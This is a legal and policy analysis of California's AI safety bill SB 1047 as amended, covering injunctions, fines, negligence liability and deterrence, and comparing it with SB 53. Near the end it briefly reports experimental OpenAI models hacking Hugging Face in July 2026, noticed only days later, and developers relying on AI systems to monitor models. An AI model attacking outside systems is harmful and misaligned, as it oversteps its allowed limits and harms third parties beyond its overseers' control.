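Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier and better-known endorsement in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and warned that striking out its basic measures would be a historic mistake. They wrote on 7 August, about a week before Wiener accepted the main amendments, so they were not endorsing the amended bill. But they strongly endorsed the whistleblower protections, most of which survived, and at least three of the four kept supporting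 the bill. Hinton signed the employees' statement, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig joined other academics in calling the bill a "solid step forward", as Axios reported. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an article in its favour as it cleared the legislature, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### The sponsors' defence

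Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill was "pretty remarkably modest". It had no licensing, no government testing of models, and no strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm it caused even if it had been careful. He still considered the bill a significant step, about as large as the European Union's AI Act, because it attached legal consequences to promises that companies could otherwise abandon. He saw a collective action problem in which companies compete to make money and release products quickly, and he did not expect them to put safety first unless the government required it.

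Like Ramakrishnan, he thought the bill would remind companies that they already owed reasonable care. He believed software firms had wrongly concluded from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post, that nobody could sue them for anything done with software. His case does not depend entirely on companies being ignorant of the law, because he also said on The Cognitive Revolution that the bill would begin to spell out what care means for an AI developer, including cybersecurity, testing and considering how others might misuse a model. Official guidance would add detail. A company that had skipped these steps would have found it harder to argue in court that nobody expected them.

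Calvin had helped to design the Frontier Model Division, but he saw "some fair points" in Anthropic's doubts about whether California could find the money and technical talent to run it well. If the Division would have struggled to hire experts, its loss mattered less than the critics supposed. Calvin also wrote that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". Injunctions would therefore be better suited to preventing a catastrophe than to correcting ordinary sloppiness.

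Wiener had told KQED that he would refuse amendments that made the bill weak. Like Calvin, he had to reassure supporters that the bill still mattered while persuading wavering legislators that it required little. Their general descriptions of its strength therefore deserve less weight than their explanations of particular clauses. When the bill passed, Calvin said in a press release from Wiener's office that "We will be safer with SB 1047", but he did not estimate how much safer.

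### An opponent who expected the bill to matter

Dean Ball opposed the bill, but his objections in *SB 1047 is Amended* show that he expected the amended text to have considerable force. He thought the Frontier Model Division still existed "in all but name", because a state board and GovOps would issue guidance that companies would come to treat as rules. He also feared that courts would end up imposing something close to strict liability, especially on developers who let anyone download their models. He granted that the bill would be a light-touch remedy if the feared risks were real.

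Marcus expected rich companies to defeat the same standard easily. Neither he nor Ball could point to a court decision about a frontier AI model, so their disagreement is over how judges and juries would have handled a new kind of case. If Ball was right, developers would have felt strong pressure to change what they did. But Ball was not confident that the bill would make AI safer, and he thought it would probably make AI worse "even if it makes it, in some sense, safer".

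### What would have to be true

The defenders' case can hold even if parts of it fail. For example, an employee's warning could stop a dangerous release even if the threat of liability had deterred nobody. But each benefit depends on factual claims, and the last row of the table applies to all of them.

| Expected benefit | Claims it depends on |
|---|---|
| Less misdirected safety work | Developers knew better than state officials which safeguards worked, and the threat of early fines would have pushed them towards worse ones |
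| Honest public protocols | Without the law, some developers would have had no plan, a vague plan, or one they quietly broke; outsiders could have spotted this in redacted documents; and companies would have responded to criticism |
| Deterrence | Executives would have expected the quality of their protocol to matter in court, and feared the cost enough to change a decision before release |
| Better research on risk | Developers would have spent more on finding and reducing dangers, and not merely on paperwork to show a judge |
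| Warnings from employees and auditors | They would have had enough access to notice a serious problem, and someone able to act would have understood it |
| Court orders before harm | The Attorney General would have learned of an extreme danger early enough to convince a judge |
| All of these | The dangerous models would have come from developers the bill covered, and slowly enough for people to respond |

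## What the state could have done before a disaster

Section 22606 of the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation and ask a judge to order the company to stop, even if the violation had hurt nobody. Marcus overlooked these injunctions when he thought the state could do nothing about an AI company's obvious negligence until it ended in disaster. He was partly right about the bill's large fines on developers.

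### What each remedy required

Section 22606(a) lists what the Attorney General could win in court. Only some of the items carry conditions.

| Remedy | Against whom | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a later violation | Developers | From 2026, a violation that causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
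| Fine at the level set in the Labor Code | Developers and contractors that break the whistleblower rules | The conduct also violates the Labor Code |
| Fine of up to $50,000, then $100,000, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations | Cluster operators and auditors | No harm needed, but most auditor violations must be intentional or reckless |
| Injunction, or a court's declaration of what the law requires | Anyone who violates the act | None |
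| Damages, legal costs and any other relief the court thinks appropriate | Anyone who violates the act | None listed |

The main fine had a much lower threshold than critical harm, which starts at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. A violation that caused one injury, some property damage or a theft would have been enough, so the state could have punished a company after a minor accident that gave warning of a worse one. If a developer had neglected the required cybersecurity and an intruder had copied its model, the state could probably have fined the developer for the theft alone, even if the thief never used the model, because the clause does not limit whose property counts.

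The state could also seek a fine before any harm occurred, since "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" was enough. The bill does not define "imminent", and the wording leaves some doubt about whether it applies to "threat" as well as "risk". On a broad reading, releasing a model that could help people build biological weapons would qualify immediately, while on a narrow one the state would have to show that somebody was about to use the model that way. Courts had to interpret the act liberally, which favours the broad reading, but judges are often reluctant to read penalty clauses broadly.

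The August amendments moved the harm condition from injunctions to fines. In the July text, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, the condition applied to injunctions but not to fines. The March version already limited injunctions this way, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

The LessWrong post described an early lawsuit against a company with a grossly inadequate testing plan. Under the July text, the state could have fined that company, but could have obtained a shutdown only if there was harm or imminent danger. The enrolled text would have let the state obtain an order to fix the plan, but not a large fine.

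The state may also have been able to seek penalties before any harm occurred under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws and has its own civil penalties. California used it alongside a specific labour statute when it sued Uber in 2020, as the California Court of Appeal's *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* recounts. SB 1047 expressly left other laws in force. But a judge might have refused to allow such a suit, because legislators had just deliberately removed most fines for violations that caused no harm.

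The clause on auditors appears to contain a drafting mistake. It singles out violations of the paragraph that requires developers to publish the audit report, but the ban on misrepresentations by auditors is in the next paragraph. The clause would probably still have applied to a dishonest auditor, because it also covers intentional violations of the other audit rules.

### What an injunction could enforce

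The Attorney General could have sought an injunction to enforce any duty in the act. Some violations would have been easy to prove, such as failing to publish a protocol, hire an auditor or report an incident. Companies would also have had to carry out their protocols as written. If a company had skipped a test it had promised to run before release, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block the release until the company ran the test.

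A developer that kept a model running after the shutdown conditions in its protocol arose would also have broken the protocol, and therefore the law. Calvin noted that the August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, but a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown under the general power to grant injunctions. Deletion would have been harder to justify if locking the model away removed the danger.

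A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can respond with fines or jail. The amended bill could therefore have led to punishment for conduct that had not yet harmed anyone, but only after a judge had ordered the company to stop.

The most important duty to enforce was the ban in section 22603(c) on releasing or using a model that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) pointed out that an earlier version only told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. After consulting a dictionary, the committee concluded that the word might require only a good effort, and replaced it with a prohibition.

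The ban did not apply to training. The March version had prohibited developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, but the June amendments dropped this. The state could still have gone to court over training if the developer lacked a protocol, a shutdown capability or adequate security. If the developer had met these requirements, the state could not have stopped the training merely because the resulting model might be dangerous. These duties also did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's federal government contract.

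In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic complained about the power to seek injunctions, which it called "broad authority to enforce the entire bill". Anthropic also told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it had no reason to exaggerate, and its letter is good evidence that developers would have taken the threat of an injunction seriously.

A bigger difficulty is that the Attorney General had to know about a dangerous release in time to act. The bill did not require developers to tell the state before releasing a model. The first statement of compliance, which had to assess the harms the model might cause, was due up to 30 days after the developer first released the model or put it to use. Developers had to keep their test results but did not have to send them to anyone. An order that arrives a month after anyone can download a model is nearly useless, because people will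 already have copies.

The August amendments improved the timing for models that a developer used internally before release. In the July text, the 30 days began when the developer made the model available for commercial or public use. In the enrolled text, they could begin earlier, when the developer started using the model for its own work. A company that did this for several months before selling the model would have had to file its risk assessment while the state could still block the public release. In other cases, the Attorney General's advance warning would have had to come from an employee, an incident report, an audit or the published protocol.

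### What the state would have had to prove

Calvin's test for an injunction requires a threat of irreparable injury. California courts apply a less strict test when a public body sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions. Bird (1983) set out that test for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*.

The case concerned a hazardous waste site in the desert. Imperial County had given IT Corporation a permit that, as the trial court read it, covered waste from geothermal plants and pesticide containers, along with emergency spills. The company also took in other industrial waste, and the county's planning director found that about 66% of the waste over two months of operation came from outside the geothermal and pesticide industries. The county asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial. The judge granted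 it, and the company objected that the judge had not weighed the harm to each side.

The Supreme Court upheld the order and gave a test in two stages:

1. The public body shows a reasonable probability that it will win at trial. The court then presumes that the possible harm to the public outweighs the possible harm to the defendant.
2. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the court compares the actual harms, and also considers how certain the outcome of the trial is.

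Bird reasoned that legislators who authorise injunctions against a practice have already decided that it causes significant public harm. IT Corporation stood to lose substantial revenue, but that was not grave or irreparable harm, and the company could still process the waste its permit allowed.

SB 1047 expressly authorised injunctions, so the presumption would very likely have applied. Some California laws go further, including one published by FindLaw that does not require the state to allege irreparable damage. SB 1047 had no such wording. A developer could have argued that the omission mattered, but the 1983 test does not depend on it. A later decision, summarised by the law firm Severson, applied the presumption to orders requiring a defendant to take action, though courts examine those more closely. An order to publish a protocol or run a test would be one of these.

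The test helps the state most when the violation is obvious, such as a missing audit. It helps much less with the ban on dangerous releases, because the Attorney General would first have to show that the model probably did pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The company would bring the engineers who built the model, and the state would need experts able to answer them. A company with only one product might also persuade the judge that delaying its release would do the company grave harm. The judge would then compare the harms, and the size of the possible disaster would count in the state's favour. Bird wrote that the aim is to limit the damage from a wrong interim decision, and a wrongly delayed release is easier to put right than mass casualties.

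California has used this power against large technology companies. On 5 May 2020, the Attorney General and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors although a new state law made them employees. They asked for a preliminary injunction on 25 June and won it on 10 August. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions* (2020) applied the relaxed test because that law, too, specifically provided for injunctions. The judge refused to count compliance costs as grave harm and added that the companies should have begun paying them more than two years earlier.

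Marcus feared that any case might take many years, but this one produced an order in about three months. The Court of Appeal then suspended the order while the companies appealed, according to Clark Hill's *Uber and Lyft to Stay in California … for Now* (2020). It upheld the injunction that October, according to Justia's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc*. In November, voters approved a ballot measure, heavily financed by Uber and Lyft, that made the drivers contractors again. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following February, as At the Lectern's *Supreme Court won’t disturb preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft* (2021) noted. By then, the companies could ask the trial court to cancel the order.

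A similar suspension in an AI case could have let a company release its model during the appeal. Judges might have been less willing to grant one when the harm was irreversible. They would also have had a harder case to decide, because few disputes about the risks of a new AI model would be as one-sided as the Uber case. Everyone could see how Uber treated its drivers, and the trial judge found the state's likelihood of winning "overwhelming".

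### How large the fines were

The fines depended on what the developer's training compute would cost at average cloud prices. Salaries, research and the company's profits from the model did not count. The table compares the highest fines for two training runs with the $1 million cap in SB 53. The last two columns show the higher of the two SB 1047 fines as a share of annual revenue, for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold and for one with twenty times that revenue.

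| Cost of training compute | First violation (10%) | Later violation (30%) | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | 60% | 3% |
| Any cost, under SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The top SB 1047 fines would have been a serious expense for a company with $500 million of revenue, though such a company could hardly afford a $1 billion training run without outside investors. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. A $300 million fine would have cost it less than eight hours of revenue, and a $10 million fine about fifteen minutes.

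SB 1047's maximum fines were between 10 and 300 times as large as SB 53's, but the state could have imposed them in fewer situations. SB 53 allows a fine for a harmless failure to follow a safety plan, for which the amended SB 1047 would usually have allowed only an injunction and the recovery of legal costs. The fines under either law are small for a company the size of Alphabet, but an injunction could be far more expensive. If a new model was expected to earn $10 million a day, an order delaying it for a month would cost about $300 million, as much as the highest fine in the table.

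The injunction was therefore the state's strongest tool before a disaster, because it did not require harm to have occurred and because a delay could cost a company more than a fine. But a company lost little by breaking the rules until the state noticed. It could skip a promised test, wait to see whether anyone objected, and run the test if a judge ordered it to. Under the July text, the company could have faced a large fine for skipping the test in the first place.

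### Who would have read the filings

The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, so developers would have sent their filings to the Attorney General's office. The enrolled bill did not require anyone there to review them, and it set up no technical team. Any fines would have gone into a fund for the office's enforcement work, but only after the state had won a case.

The Division would have reviewed developers' certifications every year and received any changes to their protocols within 10 business days. It could not have fined a company or blocked a release, so removing it did not take those powers from the state, but the state did lose a group of specialists whose job would have been to notice when those powers were needed.

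A year later, legislators were still trying to create similar expertise. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would require the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, to set up an AI programme and put a team in charge of AI law and policy. Two committees had approved the bill unanimously. The proposal suggests that the department did not yet have the kind of team that SB 1047's filings would have required.

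The work might have been manageable without a new office. In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee thought only a handful of organisations could train a model large enough to qualify. A few lawyers with two or three technical advisers could read their protocols and audit reports, and the Attorney General could have hired outside experts for a lawsuit. The Division might have been slow to start. The July text created its supervisory board only from January 2026, and the Division needed legislators' approval to spend the fees it collected. Calvin had already conceded that finding money and skilled staff would be difficult.

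GovOps could not have reviewed companies' documents in the Division's place, because the bill gave it no power to demand them. It also could not have ordered a test or postponed a release. The nine-member Board of Frontier Models had no authority over individual companies either. The Attorney General might have asked the Board's experts for informal advice, but the bill did not give those experts access to unredacted protocols or incident reports.

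Developers would have had to consider GovOps's guidance, so a judge might have treated ignoring it as a sign of carelessness. But the first edition was not due until January 2027, two years after the act would ordinarily have taken effect. Until then, the Attorney General would have had to rely on federal guidance, industry practice and expert witnesses to show what a responsible developer would do.

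The amendments also removed the Division's role in emergencies. Under the July text, it would have issued guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. An advisory committee would have told the Governor when a declaration might be necessary. The enrolled text did not reassign this work, so no state body would have had the job of planning a response if a model had started causing serious damage. Incident reports would have gone within 72 hours to the Attorney General, who could sue. SB 53 sends reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California Legislature analysis. That office is better placed than the Attorney General to organise a response.

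### False statements without the perjury penalty

Under the July text, a senior officer who knowingly certified something false could have been charged with perjury. The enrolled text removed the perjury penalty and set no separate fine for lying in a statement of compliance. Calvin wrote that such statements would fall under existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies. He did not name the law, but section 115 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office. To use it, a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court that a statement of compliance was an instrument, which a perjury case would not have required.

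Either charge would have been hard to prove unless an officer had lied outright. An officer who falsely stated that the company had run a test could have faced both. But much of the statement consisted of judgements about how likely a model was to cause harm and whether the company's protocol might fail to prevent it. An officer could be badly wrong about those without lying, and perjury law does not punish honest mistakes.

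The perjury clause might still have made officers more careful, since few executives would sign under it without questioning their staff closely. The enrolled text kept part of that pressure by requiring the officer to describe how they had checked the company's compliance, including which materials they had reviewed and what testing supported the statement. If they had checked very little, the Attorney General could have seen that from the filing and asked for the full protocol.

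## Whether liability after a disaster would have changed developers' choices

Under the amended bill, a developer's liability after a disaster would often have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, so the August change to the legal standard affects deterrence as well as early enforcement.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The July text required developers to name, before training, certain tests and the results that would give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enrolled text required only a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk.

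Suppose a developer plans a model that might help people make biological weapons. It hires specialists, prepares every test a careful company would run, and designs strong safeguards. The specialists warn that no existing test can show how much the finished model would help a determined attacker, who may find a prompt that no tester tried. Under the July text, the developer would probably have broken the law by starting to train, since it could not name a test result that gave reasonable assurance. Under the enrolled text, it could have trained the model, because it had planned its testing as carefully as anyone could expect.

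Calvin justified the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care also involves weighing the burden of a precaution against its benefit. Mowshowitz contrasted this with nuclear power, where he said regulators demand as much safety as a plant can reasonably achieve, without that balancing.

Some conduct would have failed either standard. A company that let anyone download a dangerous model could hardly have relied on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

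Lawyers disagree about whether negligence law covers a company that takes every available precaution but releases a model that is still dangerous. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that it does not, because a court looks for a precaution the company should have added and would find none. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that courts can find it negligent to do something at all. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. The amended bill would have largely settled the question for covered models, because it banned any release that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The weaker standard would therefore have mattered most before release, when a company was deciding whether to train a model it might not be able to test properly.

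### The four factors and the industry norm

Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's enrolled text lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. It calls them "relevant but not conclusive":

1. The quality of the developer's safety and security protocol.
2. How faithfully the developer implemented and followed it.
3. How the protocol, both as written and as carried out, measured up against those of rivals with similarly powerful models.
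4. How well and how thoroughly the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

The California Legislature's June draft used similar factors only as a guide for model jury instructions, which the Frontier Model Division would have written and the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt. The enrolled text would have made the factors part of the law, giving developers a firmer idea of what a court would examine.

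Comparison with other developers could have raised standards. If one of five leading companies had adopted a better test and published it, the other four would have had a reason to adopt it too, because after a disaster a lawyer could ask why the company responsible had not used it. But all five might have skipped an expensive test and defended themselves by saying that the others had skipped it too, as the commenter on Aaronson's post had feared. A company that adopted the test alone would have paid for it and gained some legal protection, but it might have felt safe enough without that protection.

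A court does not have to accept a low industry norm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. The words "not conclusive" would have left a California judge free to reason the same way. The first and fourth factors would also have let a court judge a company's work on its merits, whatever its rivals had done.

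Someone would still have had to persuade the court that the whole industry was careless. Ramakrishnan argues that expert witnesses might be scarce because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Many outside specialists used to work there and may still own shares. Independent testing organisations depend on the companies for access to their models, and academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with them.

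He suggests that legislators consider a tougher rule. A company would owe extra damages, and its directors would be personally liable, if it caused a catastrophe after omitting a safeguard that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This rule would push standards towards the best practice in the industry. The bill's third factor allowed, but did not require, a court to hold such an omission against the company.

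### What the bill added to negligence law

Negligence law already covered AI developers. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Ramakrishnan was referring to this duty when he told Marcus in 2024 that the bill mostly clarified existing law, and that the clarification would help deter companies unaware of that law.

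This argument was stronger in 2024 than it would have been a year or two later. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. On 6 November, plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. By the end of 2025, large AI companies almost certainly knew that people could sue them for negligence. The bill might still have clarified how far a developer's duty of care extends when a third party misuses its model to attack other people, which those lawsuits did not settle.

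The bill also went beyond clarification in several ways:

- The Attorney General could have sought damages, including punitive damages, without waiting for a victim to sue.
- Developers had to keep their full protocols and test records for as long as a model was available, plus five years, so a court would have had evidence to examine.
- A company could not have used its terms of service to escape liability for breaking the act or to pass it on to customers.
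- Courts could have made affiliated companies pay if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, and that structure would have blocked recovery.
- Developers had to take reasonable care to make harms traceable to their models.

The bill might also have extended developers' liability to purely financial losses. Negligence law usually does not compensate people who lose money without suffering injury or property damage, as many businesses would if a cyberattack shut down a power grid. The bill let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages" for any violation and did not exclude such losses, although a judge might have applied the usual limit anyway.

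Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill, apart from employees asking a court to stop retaliation, so private victims could not have used it to sue. The June draft had mentioned damages for "persons aggrieved", but the enrolled text dropped those words and did not specify whether the Attorney General would pass any damages on to victims.

Victims would have kept their existing right to sue for negligence. They could have used the published documents as evidence and asked a judge for the unredacted records. California's Evidence Code also lets a court presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury that law was meant to prevent. That presumption would have helped victims more where the bill set a clear duty, such as following the written protocol, than where it required only reasonable care, because there they would have had to prove carelessness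 anyway.

SB 53 has since provided part of this benefit. Transformer's 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the policies companies publish under that law could help judges and juries decide what reasonable care means.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

The standard economic model of deterrence assumes that a company cares only about money. Such a company will buy a safeguard if:

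*cost of the safeguard < fall in the probability of disaster × damages payable × chance that a court holds the company liable*

This illustrative table uses figures that Ramakrishnan invented for an example in which a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes, with total costs of $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The table adds an assumed 50% chance that a court would hold the developer liable. Each row shows what the developer would pay to move up one level, and what it would expect to save by doing so.

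| Change in safety programme | Extra cost | Probability of disaster | Expected saving if the company could pay all damages | Expected saving if it can lose only $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to basic | $10 million | 2% to 1% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 1% to 0.5% | $500 million | $12.5 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.5% to 0.1% | $400 million | $10 million |

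If the company could pay for all the damage, every improvement would clearly be worth its cost. Because it can lose only its assets, it pays for only the basic programme, even though another $190 million would cut the risk of a $200 billion disaster by nine-tenths. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. If the chance of liability fell below 20%, even the basic programme would not be worth its cost to the company.

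Adding fines or punitive damages on top of compensation would not help, since the disaster would already have cost the company everything it had. Stricter liability has the same limitation. Another Lawfare article, about an earlier version of SB 1047, argued that developers should pay for the harm they cause even when they have been careful, so that they take all of it into account. But a company can't lose more than its assets, so it would still ignore any damage beyond them.

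Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better than strict liability here because a careful company may avoid paying altogether. In the illustration, suppose a court would find the company negligent nine times in ten with only the basic programme, but once in ten with the advanced one. The advanced programme would then reduce the company's expected loss from $45 million to $2.5 million, a saving slightly larger than the extra $40 million it costs. This works only if the company expects courts to tell a good safety programme from a mediocre one, and the bill's four factors might have given it more reason to expect that.

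In this example, the comprehensive programme would not pay for itself even under negligence law. With no safeguards and certain liability, the company would expect to lose 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, which is half of what the programme costs. These figures are Ramakrishnan's own, yet he says a negligence rule gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the programme.

The problem is less severe for a company as large as Alphabet, which could pay for a disaster costing many billions of dollars. But a rich company might put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and the bill's rule on affiliated companies was aimed at this. The rule would not have helped with an independent developer that had too little money, and the bill did not require developers to carry insurance. Kierans and colleagues note that a 1957 federal law caps liability in the nuclear industry at the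 most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can therefore expect quick payment, but the cap does not limit the damage an accident might cause.

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability could make a company more reckless after a first disaster. If the company expects the case to bankrupt it, it may release a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop such a release, which a claim for damages alone would not do.

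### How companies respond in practice

Ramakrishnan accepts that executives may respond imperfectly to these incentives, but he argues that negligence law also strengthens the people inside a company who worry about risk. The company's chief lawyer can tell executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruinous liability. If the four factors had been written into law, that lawyer could have cited a specific list.

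But the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for risks in its models. If it studies a risk and releases the model anyway, its research may become evidence that it knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI, because society depends on developers to discover and explain risks that nobody yet understands well.

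The amended bill would have reduced this problem, improving on the negligence law it was built on. Developers would have had to assess whether their models could cause critical harm and keep records of the tests, and a poor investigation would have counted against them under the fourth factor. A company could still have chosen easy tests or worded its findings cautiously, but it could not lawfully have skipped the assessment.

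The evidence from other industries is indirect. Ramakrishnan cites research on corporate offenders, including a 1993 study of criminal fraud by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, to support the view that reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Fraud often hurts customers and investors, who can take their business elsewhere. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers or investors, although customers might leave a company that had caused one.

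He also cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawsuits had helped start car safety recalls. To win, lawyers often had to hire engineers to examine a car's design, and these examinations uncovered defects. This is better evidence that liability can improve safety, but the process depends on accidents happening often enough for people to learn from them. Lawyers cannot investigate a catastrophe before it happens, though they could investigate smaller AI accidents that reveal the same weakness.

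Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability. In September 2024, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, which lets injured people sue, was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In his 2026 article, he writes that these capabilities are now emerging and that liability cannot be the main protection against them. He wants independent experts or officials to have the legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

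### Proving the cause

The chance of liability in the model also depends on proving what caused the disaster. To win one of the bill's main fines after a disaster, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer's violation caused the harm, not just that someone had used its AI model.

If a terrorist used an AI model to plan a biological attack, and the developer had skipped a test it had promised to run, the developer could argue that the test would have missed the danger or that the terrorist would have succeeded without the model. The terrorist might also have used several companies' models, textbooks and help from other people. If the terrorist had died or destroyed the records, investigators might never establish which source made the attack possible.

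The bill would have weakened a developer's argument that the terrorist did not need its model. The bill's exclusion for public information did not count other covered models as public sources, so a developer could not have relied on it merely because a rival's covered model gave the same answer. The exclusion could have applied if a model below the bill's thresholds gave that answer to anyone who asked.

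A case might have been easier to prove if the model had acted on its own, especially if the developer had kept good records. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, a jury should be able to infer negligence from that behaviour alone. The amended bill had no such rule, so the state would have needed other evidence that the developer had been negligent.

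In the worst case, no court would be left to hold a trial. The chance of paying damages would then be zero, so any safeguard in the model would have no financial value. Executives would still want to survive, but that gives them a reason to be careful with or without a law.

Weil has proposed making companies pay for such risks in advance. If a model caused a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court could award punitive damages reflecting the larger danger, even if the company had not been malicious or reckless. The amended bill allowed punitive damages only under California's usual rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. A merely careless company could have faced a fine and the cost of the accident, but no punitive damages for the catastrophe it narrowly avoided.

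## Whether published safety protocols would have constrained developers

After a disaster, a court would have compared a company's conduct with its safety and security protocol. The protocol could have constrained the company long before a disaster if it contained real commitments and somebody noticed when the company broke them. The first year of SB 53 offers some evidence of what publishing such protocols achieves.

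### The duties in section 22603 and SB 53

The table sets the main duties in section 22603 of the California Legislature's enrolled text beside the closest provisions of SB 53.

| Subject | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections, including against well-funded attackers | A description of how the company secures unreleased model weights, with no minimum level |
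| Shutdown | The ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls, and written conditions for doing so | No duty |
| Safety plan | Objective requirements, detailed enough for an outsider to check easily | A description of the company's approach to ten topics, with no required level of detail |
| Tests | Private records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | A public summary of risk assessments and their results with each new model |
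| Changes to the plan | A new redacted copy within 30 days, and dated records of revisions | A new copy within 30 days, with a public justification |
| Statement of compliance | Yearly, signed by a senior officer | No duty, but a ban on materially false or misleading statements |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | No duty |

Under SB 53, a company with poor security can comply by describing its practices accurately and following them. The amended SB 1047 set a loose standard, requiring protections that were reasonable and suited to the model's risks. A company training a model that might help people make biological weapons could not have met that standard with ordinary office security, regardless of what it wrote in its protocol.

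Requiring a shutdown capability might not have changed much, because a company that runs a model on servers it controls can usually switch it off already. The requirement to describe in detail, before training, when the developer would shut a model down would probably have been more useful. But such a plan only works if someone notices that the conditions for a shutdown have arisen. When experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later, according to OpenAI's own account as reported in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The testing nonprofit METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking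 spree* (Johnson, 2026).

SB 53 gives the public more information about test results than the amended SB 1047 would have, because SB 1047 would have let developers keep their detailed records private. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary by the time they release a model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It also requires them to explain redactions in their published documents, which SB 1047 did not.

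The yearly statement of compliance, which would have included an assessment of the model's risks, might have filled some of this gap. The bill exempted the state's copies of protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, but it did not exempt these statements. A journalist could have requested one, although the Attorney General might have refused under a general exemption.

In his guide to the bill, Mowshowitz expected it also to alert the public when companies were training covered models, because a developer had to publish its protocol before training began. Critics could have criticized a weak protocol before the company had spent $100 million on the model. A company that reused one general protocol for every model would have revealed much less, and the bill does not clearly rule that out.

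### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, treats SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Like Anthropic in 2024, the report warns that premature rules may lock in bad policies, but also that waiting leaves people exposed to serious dangers. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and state bodies are supposed to check their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have followed similar approaches.

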